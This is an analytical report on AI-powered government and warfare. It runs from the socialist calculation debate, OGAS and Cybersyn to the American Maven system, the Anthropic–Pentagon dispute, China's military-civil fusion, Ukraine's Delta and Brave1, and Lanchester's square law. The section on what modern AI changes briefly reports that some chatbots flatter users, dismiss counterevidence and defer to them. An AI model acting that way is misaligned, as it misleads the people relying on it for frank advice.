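One explanation for such failures comes from the socialist calculation debate, which began before either project. Economists had known since the early twentieth century that a socialist planner who wanted to make the best use of resources would have to solve the same equations that describe a perfectly competitive market, but they disagreed about whether any planner could.

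Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the harder problem was getting the numbers. Statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide what somebody should do. A planner's figures may show 200 tonnes of pipe in a depot. The foreman knows that half of it is rusty and that the crane driver is away until Tuesday, but may never have put either fact into words. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" and pointed out that others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or helps to make it.

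The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). In the market process he described, prices start anywhere, rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand, until every market balances. For example, if people want to buy 120 − 2p loaves at a price of p and bakers want to sell p loaves, then at a price of 30 buyers want 60 loaves but bakers offer only 30, so the price rises. At a price of 40, buyers want 40 loaves and bakers offer 40, so the market balances. With thousands of goods, reaching this balance may take a long time. Lange asked, "so what's the trouble?", and said that a computer could solve the supply and demand equations in less than a second.

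Lange's computer needs the formulas for bread and everything else before it can start. Lange answers the objection that nobody could do the calculations, but he hardly addresses Hayek's point that nobody has all the data. A planner who asks bakers for their formulas may also get false answers, because a baker who admits to spare capacity can expect a higher target.

Hayek's argument cannot explain why the Soviet Union didn't build OGAS, since the project ended before its planners could discover what their data lacked. At most it suggests that a finished network would have disappointed them. Glushkov understood part of this problem. In recordings made in 1982, published as *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, he said that small computers should process much of the data from scientific instruments on the spot, because sending it all to one large machine would become too complicated as the volume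 grew. He also said that he delegated decisions at his institute and refused to overrule a deputy after listening to a complaint for five minutes. By his account this worked with two levels of management but not with three or more, because his deputies would not delegate in turn.

Chile is better evidence for Hayek's argument. The simulator performed badly when the team tested it on national statistics. Beer blamed delays in the data, but Medina describes a deeper problem. The engineers were modelling an economy that kept changing, and they had only some of the variables. Inflation, hoarding, strikes and American pressure were becoming more important than factory output, and five daily figures per plant could not capture all of them.

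The October strike complicates Hayek's case. A blocked road outside a town is the kind of local fact he had in mind, and people sent thousands of such facts to Santiago in time for officials to use them. They could do this because a telex carries words as well as numbers, and because for a few weeks the government had one main aim, to keep essential goods moving. War often gives a government a similarly simple aim. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against planning a whole peacetime economy than against coordinating ministries during a short crisis.

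### Agencies and the data that give them power

The second explanation is that agencies guard their data because the data give them power. If only one ministry knows how many tractors its factories can build, it can bargain for an easy target. It loses that advantage if the finance ministry sees the same records. Glushkov met this problem even in his own institute. His deputies tried for six months to divide up its floor space and failed, partly because departments kept revising how much they needed. He decided that one technical worker should keep the records, with fixed standards for each machine, because double counting was the basis of "all the frauds".

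OGAS fits this explanation well. The military would not share with civilians, the statistical and planning agencies both wanted to keep their influence, and the Party congress approved only the systems that left each organisation in charge of its own records. Peters contrasts this with the ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969 with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation between researchers. He writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet side, because ARPANET connected research computers without taking over anybody's job, whereas OGAS would have changed how ministries planned, paid and reported.

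The price of OGAS, 100 billion roubles, gave even a finance minister who wasn't jealous a reason to hesitate. The Soviet Union was also short of computers. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 there and 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). This shortage would have slowed OGAS, but it doesn't explain why the leadership refused to start a smaller version that ministries had to share.

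In Chile one agency controlled the factories, the money and the project, and the mainframe produced its first results in March 1972, about four months after Beer arrived. That supports the bureaucratic explanation, because the network spread quickly where there were few rival owners to persuade. Even so, managers often forgot to send their figures. The team sometimes won them over with a free telex machine, and one appliance maker abandoned its work on Cybersyn when the manager who supported it left. One engineer told Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the idea behind the project. The resulting gaps in the data seem to have come more from managers' indifference to the system than from fear of it.

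### What rulers hear

The third explanation is that officials tell rulers what they want to hear. This is especially dangerous in an autocracy, because a ruler who punishes bad news hears less of it, and there is no free press or lost election to reveal what officials leave out. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper on how dictators make mistakes, models how the problem can reinforce itself. In the model, repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore picks subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

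Soviet managers falsified figures at every level of reporting, according to *The Information Infrastructures of State Socialism*, an unsigned essay that draws on Peters. OGAS was never built, but false figures would have made its output unreliable. Managers also had a reason to oppose a network that might expose them. Glushkov writes in his memoir that officials judged ideas by who else had adopted them. When the State Planning Committee rejected one of his proposals because the Americans had nothing like it, he persuaded a Swedish computer firm to advertise the concept and sent the committee a printed copy. The committee then rushed to catch up with Sweden. Glushkov's story flatters him, but it suggests that officials cared more about avoiding blame than about being right.

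This explanation fits Chile poorly. Allende had an opposition press, a hostile Congress and strikers in the streets to tell him what was going wrong. Flores concluded that no information system could cure runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. Beer did propose a way to bypass flattering officials by putting meters in a sample of homes, so that people could register their pleasure or displeasure at a politician's televised speech. Such meters could help people or endanger them, depending on who reads the results. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build them systems like Cybersyn.

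Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that modern AI can make it harder for autocrats to find out what people think, even though it can estimate opinion from messages and movements without an election. An algorithm trained on data from a frightened society learns what people dare to say, and its results then confirm what the ruler already believes. Democracies use biased algorithms too, but the people harmed can notice, protest and sometimes win a correction. In an autocracy, those at the top may not see the bias.

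The evidence that autocracies gain from AI concerns suppressing unrest and encouraging innovation, not running a state through one network. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined data on Chinese AI firms, government purchasing contracts and local unrest over about a decade. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other. Their purchasing records came from Chinese municipalities and covered six years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. In one Russian example, police have used the Moscow metro's face-payment system to identify people who joined earlier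 protests, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

Both arguments can be right. Beraja and colleagues measured whether a regime can suppress protest and help an industry grow, not whether its leaders understand the country, which is what Farrell and colleagues doubt. Cameras that deter protest may even leave rulers less informed, because rulers learn from protests which policies people hate. Farrell and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism but no comparable data, so the evidence that AI helps autocrats keep power is stronger than the evidence that it misleads them. For an AI-powered state, whether leaders are misled matters more, because a government that can suppress protest can still start a war based on a false estimate of its enemy.

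### What modern AI changes

AI and cheap computing have removed the technical obstacles that took up much of both teams' time. Chilean engineers modelled factories by hand, fed the models into the mainframe on punched cards and at one point waited more than 48 hours for results. A government no longer has to limit itself to five figures per factory because its only available computer can't process more, and software can now read repair logs, invoices and a foreman's messages directly. The calculations Lange wanted a computer to do are also much less of an obstacle, at least where somebody can supply the equations.

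Hayek's problem has become easier but has not gone away. Much local knowledge that was never recorded in statistical tables now exists as text, images or sensor readings. AI can also compare sources, for example by checking whether a factory that reports double the output has used any more electricity. That should catch careless lies. But managers who know about the check can run machines idle to use up electricity, and AI still can't use facts that nobody has recorded.

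AI may reduce flattery for a ruler who really wants bad news, since a model has no career to protect. But the people who build and adjust the model do, and some models already tend to tell users what they want to hear. Chatbots can dismiss counterevidence and defer to the user, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*. A ruler who fires advisers for being frank can even more easily replace a model that delivers bad news.

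Agencies still fight over who controls records, much as they did in Glushkov's time. Better software makes an agency's data more useful to others, which may give the agency more reason to guard it. A leader can force every ministry to open its files, but officials are least likely to tell the truth to a leader with that much power. Chile avoided the worst of both problems for a time because CORFO had authority over the factories while the president still faced a free press and an elected opposition. An AI-powered state would likewise need enough central authority to make ministries share their records and enough outside criticism to expose the false ones.

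## How close have the United States, China and Ukraine come?

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any government runs its armed forces, treasury and diplomacy through a common AI system. The United States has gone furthest inside its armed forces, where more than 100,000 people use one AI platform. Ukraine has built narrower links that reach outside the military, so that a drone pilot's video can lead to an order at a factory. China has the broadest policy, but outsiders know much more about what it plans and buys than about what it uses.

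### The American strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memo to senior leaders and commanders. Under the strategy, the department is to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
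| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations prepare the forces for opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
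| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Each project had six months, until 9 July, to give its first demonstration to its intended users. The memo also calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any rule not set by statute. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than delay.

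The orders about data matter most for integration. Every part of the department had 30 days to give its Chief Digital and AI Office a catalogue of the data it holds. That office can now order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. The seven-day limit, which the Soviet network OGAS never had, makes it harder for officials to withhold data by ignoring requests. But the order applies only within the department, so it doesn't bind the Treasury or the State Department.

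GenAI.mil has the clearest results. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025, a month before the memo, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that two thirds of the intended users had used it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added on 31 August, nearly nine months after the launch. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data, whereas the memo promised models at every classification level. People use ChatGPT there mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. Two million users is a remarkable number for a government system, but a count of people who log in doesn't show whether they make better decisions.

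Evidence on the other six is thin. The website of the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office lists all the projects in nearly the memo's own words and gives no results. Several related efforts have appeared elsewhere in the department:

- An agent tool to give commanders new target options "within seconds" was still an aim in June, when Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about how to govern such agents.
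- Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A map of a team is still a plan.
- In October the Pentagon launched a pilot in which AI helps manage the classification of military information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If it works, it could ease one of the main obstacles to sharing data.
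- Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials were setting deadlines for it.

Mitchell (2026) wrote in November that the early results of military AI have in some cases fallen short of the hype (*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

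### Maven Smart System

The most important American system, a software platform called Maven Smart System, is older than the strategy. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to the forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the platform using unpublished Palantir documents.

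Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Many of these sources use incompatible formats, so staff used to carry information between systems by hand, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

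Suppose a drone films a missile launcher under some trees. An image-recognition model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user then selects the launcher as a target, and Maven lists the aircraft and guns that could hit it, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. An algorithm ranks these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same map. Users can also question language models about all this in ordinary words. The models can summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest what the enemy intends and how to respond.

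People therefore still confirm what the launcher is, decide to attack it and give the order, so Maven is decision support in the sense used here. But the software determines which few of thousands of images get a yellow box, and an officer in a hurry may consider only the first weapon on the list.

The best public measure of what Maven adds comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. A targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of the team used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which analysts widely regard as the most efficient in American history. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its figures don't really support that, because they cover staff, speed and targets struck, including more than 1,000 on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, but not mistakes.

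Maven has spread quickly, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every regional command was already using it in March (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

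The deputy secretary decided in March to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget, and the department asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget. Both are meant to help connect every sensor and weapon across the services and with allies, a goal the Pentagon has pursued since 2019 but not yet reached. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work, that the services were duplicating one another's efforts, and that restrictive rules limited the use of data. The January orders are aimed directly at those rules. For now the armed forces have a widely shared picture, but they are not fully joined even to one another.

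### Links to the rest of the American government

Maven has some users outside the Pentagon, including NATO allies and parts of the intelligence community. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard plans to adopt it too. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and does police work, such as stopping smugglers, as well as military work. A shared map could show a navy captain and a Coast Guard officer the same suspicious ship. The two departments would then be sharing data, although both users would be members of the armed forces.

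No public document describes a similar link to the Treasury or to American diplomats. The January strategy includes no plan, for instance, for a system that would time sanctions to match a troop movement. Project Grant comes closest, since pressure on a rival could include money and diplomacy, but the memo describes it in a single sentence, as an intelligence project. The memo also has a classified annex, so some links may exist that are not public. A small system that served the White House could be kept secret, though one that connected thousands of officials in several departments would be hard to hide for long.

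The military and civil agencies did share a supplier. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed with the AI company Anthropic to offer Anthropic's model Claude to all three branches. Each agency used Claude for its own work, and using the same model doesn't give a treasury official access to the navy's records. In February 2026 the president ordered every agency to stop using Claude.

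### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026), and it provided Maven's language abilities. In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the US Defense Department's work.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon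 replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private company should not be able to veto uses the law allows.

Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February. If the company refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to address the risk of sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two restrictions. The court noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

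The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other civil agencies obeyed within days, cancelling contracts or cutting off access. Complying was harder for the armed forces. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software around another model, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). An officer told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March to use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

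According to Fortune, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how dependent they might be on one provider. He later promised that the department would never again rely on a single model. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

The Pentagon described its dependence on Anthropic as a technical danger, and Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The district court found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic delivers a model for military use, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off, and it has no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. The company's influence came from its contract and from the time and money the government would need to replace Claude. A state in that position has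 to negotiate, possibly during a war, with a company whose product it has built into its targeting system.

The courts have since disagreed with each other. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the judge added that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Anthropic had brought a separate case in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the Pentagon had also acted under a second law. That court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive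 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The company is still a designated risk at the Pentagon and for its contractors, as Michael insisted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The US government never broke with Anthropic completely. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos, and news reports in the court's record describe the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it. A government may find it hard to boycott a company whose capabilities it badly wants.

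Having several models to choose from makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one model's developer, but it still depends on Palantir, which builds the platform that all of them would run on. Palantir also becomes harder to leave with each older system that Maven replaces. To limit this dependence, the January strategy requires program managers to insist on modular designs, so that other firms can connect their software without the main contractor's help. Whether Maven meets that standard will matter more in the long run than which model it uses.

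### China

China's policy of military-civil fusion is older and broader than the American strategy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission, led by him, to direct it. The army opens its contracts to private firms and universities, and planners of civil projects consider military needs from the start. Chinese standards for new civilian ships, for example, provide for their use in wartime, and the army has practised landings with commercial ferries. Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less since American sanctions began to target the companies involved. Party documents now use "integrated national strategic system", which means much the same.

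Most of China's military-civil fusion involves sharing technology and industry. A ferry with a reinforced deck helps the army even if the shipping line exchanges no data with it. Fusion therefore gives China many parts of an AI-powered state but does not by itself make them act together.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the country's civil programme, "AI Plus", in August 2025. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set targets for AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Some local governments had already started using AI. Shenzhen's Futian district announced in February 2025 that it was using 70 "AI employees", built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, to handle documents and requests from the public.

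China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers both civil and military uses of AI. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, adopted in October 2025, call for the full implementation of AI Plus, more "intelligent" armed forces and a stronger integrated strategic system. These are still only aims, and listing them together does not explain how a ministry and an army command would share a decision.

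Procurement records show more about what the army wants. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 Chinese military purchases from 2020. Many were for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. This is good evidence that fusion has opened the army's market to private companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

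A purchase does not show that a system is in use. The public notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most advanced systems, and a tender shows only that an office asked for something. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, Sam Bresnick read articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many worried the army lacked good data, reliable networks and ways to test its AI. The Pentagon has trouble with data too, though American auditors blamed restrictive rules. The Chinese articles predate DeepSeek's rise, so they may understate what the army can do now.

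China is also short of computing power. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American firm Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

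The 7 percent figure compares one site with another, not China's total capacity with America's. The chip shortage probably matters most for training new models and running very large numbers of agents. Matching tax records to customs records needs far fewer chips, and a model that advises one committee needs fewer still. China could therefore do well at the lowest degree of integration while a lack of chips holds it back at the higher ones.

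Authority is less of a problem in China. Xi Jinping leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, and can order ministries to share records, which an American president could not easily do. But outsiders cannot tell whether a common AI system supports that authority, and officials who fear him still have reason to send him flattering data.

### Ukraine

Ukraine had less money than the United States or China, and it was at war. Its battle-management system, Delta, grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who began building drones and software for the army after Russia's first attack in 2014. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and soldiers' reports on a live map that troops can open on a laptop or tablet. Other parts stream video, plan drone flights and carry messages. The government formally adopted Delta in February 2023, and the defence ministry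 announced in August 2025 that it had extended the system to all levels of the forces. AI helps search the video. The ministry said in 2024 that its recognition software was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. As with Maven, people decide what to attack.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia, the civil platform, in 2020. More than 20 million people use it to show identity documents, pay taxes, register businesses or report a damaged home. Diia fetches records from different agencies' registers as needed through Trembita, a government data exchange. Each agency keeps its own records, which avoids much of the quarrel that ruined OGAS. In September 2025 the ministry added an AI assistant that can issue an income certificate after a short chat, a very modest form of delegated execution.

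A few channels connect Ukraine's civil and military systems. Since March 2022, civilians have been able to help the army find Russian troops by reporting them through a chatbot, eVorog, which checks each sender's identity through Diia. This keeps out many false reports, because a Russian agent would need a Ukrainian identity to send one.

The most original channel runs through Brave1, a Ukrainian body that several ministries and the General Staff set up in April 2023 to fund and test new defence technology. Drone units upload video of their hits and earn points once officials have checked it. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points. Units can spend their points on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market, where the state pays the manufacturer. A pilot whose drones keep missing can switch to another maker within weeks, and officials can see which products work. Battlefield data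 thus directly guides public spending and industrial production, which is still only a goal in Washington's January strategy. However, the scheme favours actions that can be filmed, so a unit that quietly holds a trench may earn few points.

Very little of this needs advanced AI. The points scheme depends mainly on video, a database, a shop, and officials who agreed to let front-line units choose. The war also removed many of the usual excuses for delay. Ukraine's experience suggests that a state can join its institutions quite closely before it hands any large decision to a model.

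Ukraine has deliberately kept other civil and military systems separate. Men of military age update their records in Reserve+, a defence ministry app, and the government promised not to send call-up papers through Diia. If people feared that the app for their driving licence might also be used to draft them, many would delete it. There is also no public evidence that Delta connects to the foreign ministry's negotiations or to decisions about sanctions. Those links still depend on people such as Mykhailo Fedorov, who led the digital ministry when it created Diia and Brave1 and became defence minister in January 2026.

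Like the Pentagon, Ukraine depends on private companies. Its front-line units rely heavily on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to communicate, and the government has allowed Delta's data to be stored on cloud servers abroad to protect it from missiles. Ukraine has less power than Washington to threaten a supplier, and fewer alternatives if one withdraws.

### Further along in civil government

Some states have more ambitious official plans for civil government than any of these three. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that a National AI System would become a non-voting advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, and that a new office would use AI to help draft laws and track their effects. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become what it calls an AI-native government by 2027. A system that advises the whole cabinet could in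 principle weigh a trade deal against a naval patrol, which Maven is not designed to do. But these are announcements by a government that wants to attract AI companies, and they do not describe any connection to the armed forces.

The table sets each state against the four degrees of integration, as far as public evidence allows.

| State | Shared data | Joint decision support | Delegated execution | Rule by a single AI |
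|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | In use across the armed forces and parts of intelligence; planned for the Coast Guard; no known link to the Treasury or diplomats | In use within the armed forces (Maven); none known across departments | Planned: agent teams for cyber defence and office work | None |
| **China** | Planned across the state; extent of military-civil data sharing unknown | Bought by the army; use unclear | Bought: autonomous vehicles; none known across ministries | None |
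| **Ukraine** | In use across the forces (Delta) and civil agencies (Diia), with narrow links between them | In use within the forces; battlefield results guide purchases, mostly without AI | In use for simple civil certificates; none known across ministries | None |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Planned across civil government | Announced: an AI adviser to the cabinet | Planned for routine public services | None |

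## When can robotic forces offset a stronger enemy?

American planners have tried three times to offset a rival's strengths with technology, most recently with AI and robots. The United States never fought the rivals these efforts were aimed at, so the efforts are better evidence of what an offset requires than of whether one works.

### The three American offsets

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the forces defending Western Europe. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force there would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not pay for much more. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) describes how he kept the army in Europe small and threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The threat became less believable once Soviet nuclear forces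 could survive an attack, because using nuclear weapons over a minor act of aggression would then risk American cities. The US Army also redesigned its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, but gave up the new structure within a few years.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and still had more troops and tanks. It planned to attack in waves, with the second moving through any gap the first one made. The Pentagon invested in precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors to find and destroy the second wave before it reached the front. William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, told Congress in 1978 that such weapons could deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". The new weapons were first tested on a large scale in 1991, when an American-led coalition beat Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest,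 in six weeks with few losses. Supporters saw this as proof that the offset worked, although Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet one and researchers have since also credited the coalition's unity, leadership and supply system.

The third offset began in 2014. By then, China and Russia had guided missiles and air defences that could keep American ships and aircraft far from their coasts, so the problem this time was the enemy's technology more than its numbers. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, wanted to restore the American lead with AI, autonomous machines and teams of people and machines. Gentile and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the effort had offset anything, but the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, and the effort also supported Project Maven.

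The sequence of three offsets is partly a later invention. Nobody in Eisenhower's government called his policy an offset. Work took the idea from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth aircraft, and used the two earlier successes to win support for a third. A former intelligence official who worked with him called the story a useful "myth".

### Shrink, link and think

Jeff Becker, a futurist working for the US Joint Staff, described what a robotic offset force might look like in *How to Beat Russia and China on the Battlefield* (The National Interest, 2018). He argued that its weapons and units must "shrink, link, and think" in some combination, and that commanders would vary the mix to suit the enemy.

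Shrinking means replacing a few large, costly machines with many small, cheap ones. Western forces have done the opposite for decades, and Becker warned that they could end up with a handful of superb ships and aircraft, each of which a single lucky shot could destroy. He expected cheap robots to escort warships and tanks at first and perhaps replace them later. But small machines have little room for shielding, so a high-powered microwave weapon can burn out their circuits. Becker suggested using several kinds of machine and spreading them widely, so that no single weapon could stop them all.

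Communication links let small machines fight as a group. One drone can find a target, a second can jam the radar that protects it and a third can attack, while one crew directs the whole swarm. Without links, Becker writes, a mass of machines is "not a unit, but a mob". But every antenna that receives orders can also receive interference, so an enemy may drown out the signal or break into the software behind it.

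The robots must also be able to make decisions on their own, because communication links will fail. Becker wants a robot that loses contact to continue its mission within limits people have set beforehand, whereas a simpler machine would stop or fly home. He adds that missiles, lasers and electronic attacks will often leave people no time to react anyway.

Becker acknowledges the drawbacks of shrinking and linking but says little about those of thinking, and he calls ethical objections premature. If a drone keeps fighting after it loses contact, its operators cannot call it off when its target turns out to be a school bus or a ceasefire has begun. The drone may also work badly. Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives the example of the Uran-9, an uncrewed Russian combat vehicle that struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and whose sensors and weapons were useless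 while it moved. Image recognition has improved much since then, but enemies can still use smoke, decoys and camouflage that were not in the software's training data.

### How much quality makes up for numbers

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of this problem in 1916. Suppose one side has A units and the other has B. Each unit on the first side destroys enemy units at a rate a, and each unit on the second side does so at a rate b. The losses are then:

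dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². A side's fighting strength therefore depends on the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number, which gives Lanchester's square law its name.

A force of 100 units can match a force of 300 only if each of its units is nine times as effective (a × 100² = b × 300², where a and b are the effectiveness of each unit on the smaller and larger sides). The ratio is nine because the larger side has three times as many shooters firing at a third as many targets. If all the units were equally effective, the 300 would destroy the 100 and have about 283 left (√(300² − 100²)). The smaller side could reach the ninefold ratio by making its units three times as deadly and three times as hard to destroy.

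The square law assumes that every unit can find and hit any enemy unit, that survivors switch to new targets at once, and that nobody retreats, hides, brings in reinforcements or runs out of ammunition. Real battles break most of these assumptions, and attempts to fit the equations to historical battles have had mixed results. If units meet in single combat or fire blindly into an area, strength no longer depends on the square of numbers, and a side outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as effective to match its enemy. A smaller side can also try to fight one part of the enemy force at a time.

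| How the smaller side fights | How effective each of its units must be, compared with an enemy unit |
|---|---|
| 100 units against 300, all at once | 9 times |
| 100 units against three groups of 100, one group after another | 3 times |
| 100 units against 300, in single combat or firing blindly | 3 times |
| 200 units against 300, all at once, after adding 100 machines | 2.25 times |

The last row shows why cheap robots are appealing. Doubling the number of units helps the smaller side as much as making each one four times as effective, and it may be easier to buy 100 adequate machines than to improve 100 excellent ones that much. Jamming is dangerous for the same reason. If the enemy cuts the links to two thirds of a swarm, and the machines without links drop out of the fight, the swarm keeps only a ninth of its strength.

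### What it costs to stop a drone

Lanchester's model leaves out money. Most public estimates put the price of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also makes, between $20,000 and $50,000. A Patriot air defence battery can shoot it down with a PAC-3 MSE missile, which costs about $4 million. If the drone costs $35,000, the missile costs about 114 times as much. Even if every missile hit, an attacker could exhaust a $2.4 billion stock of 600 missiles with $21 million worth of drones.

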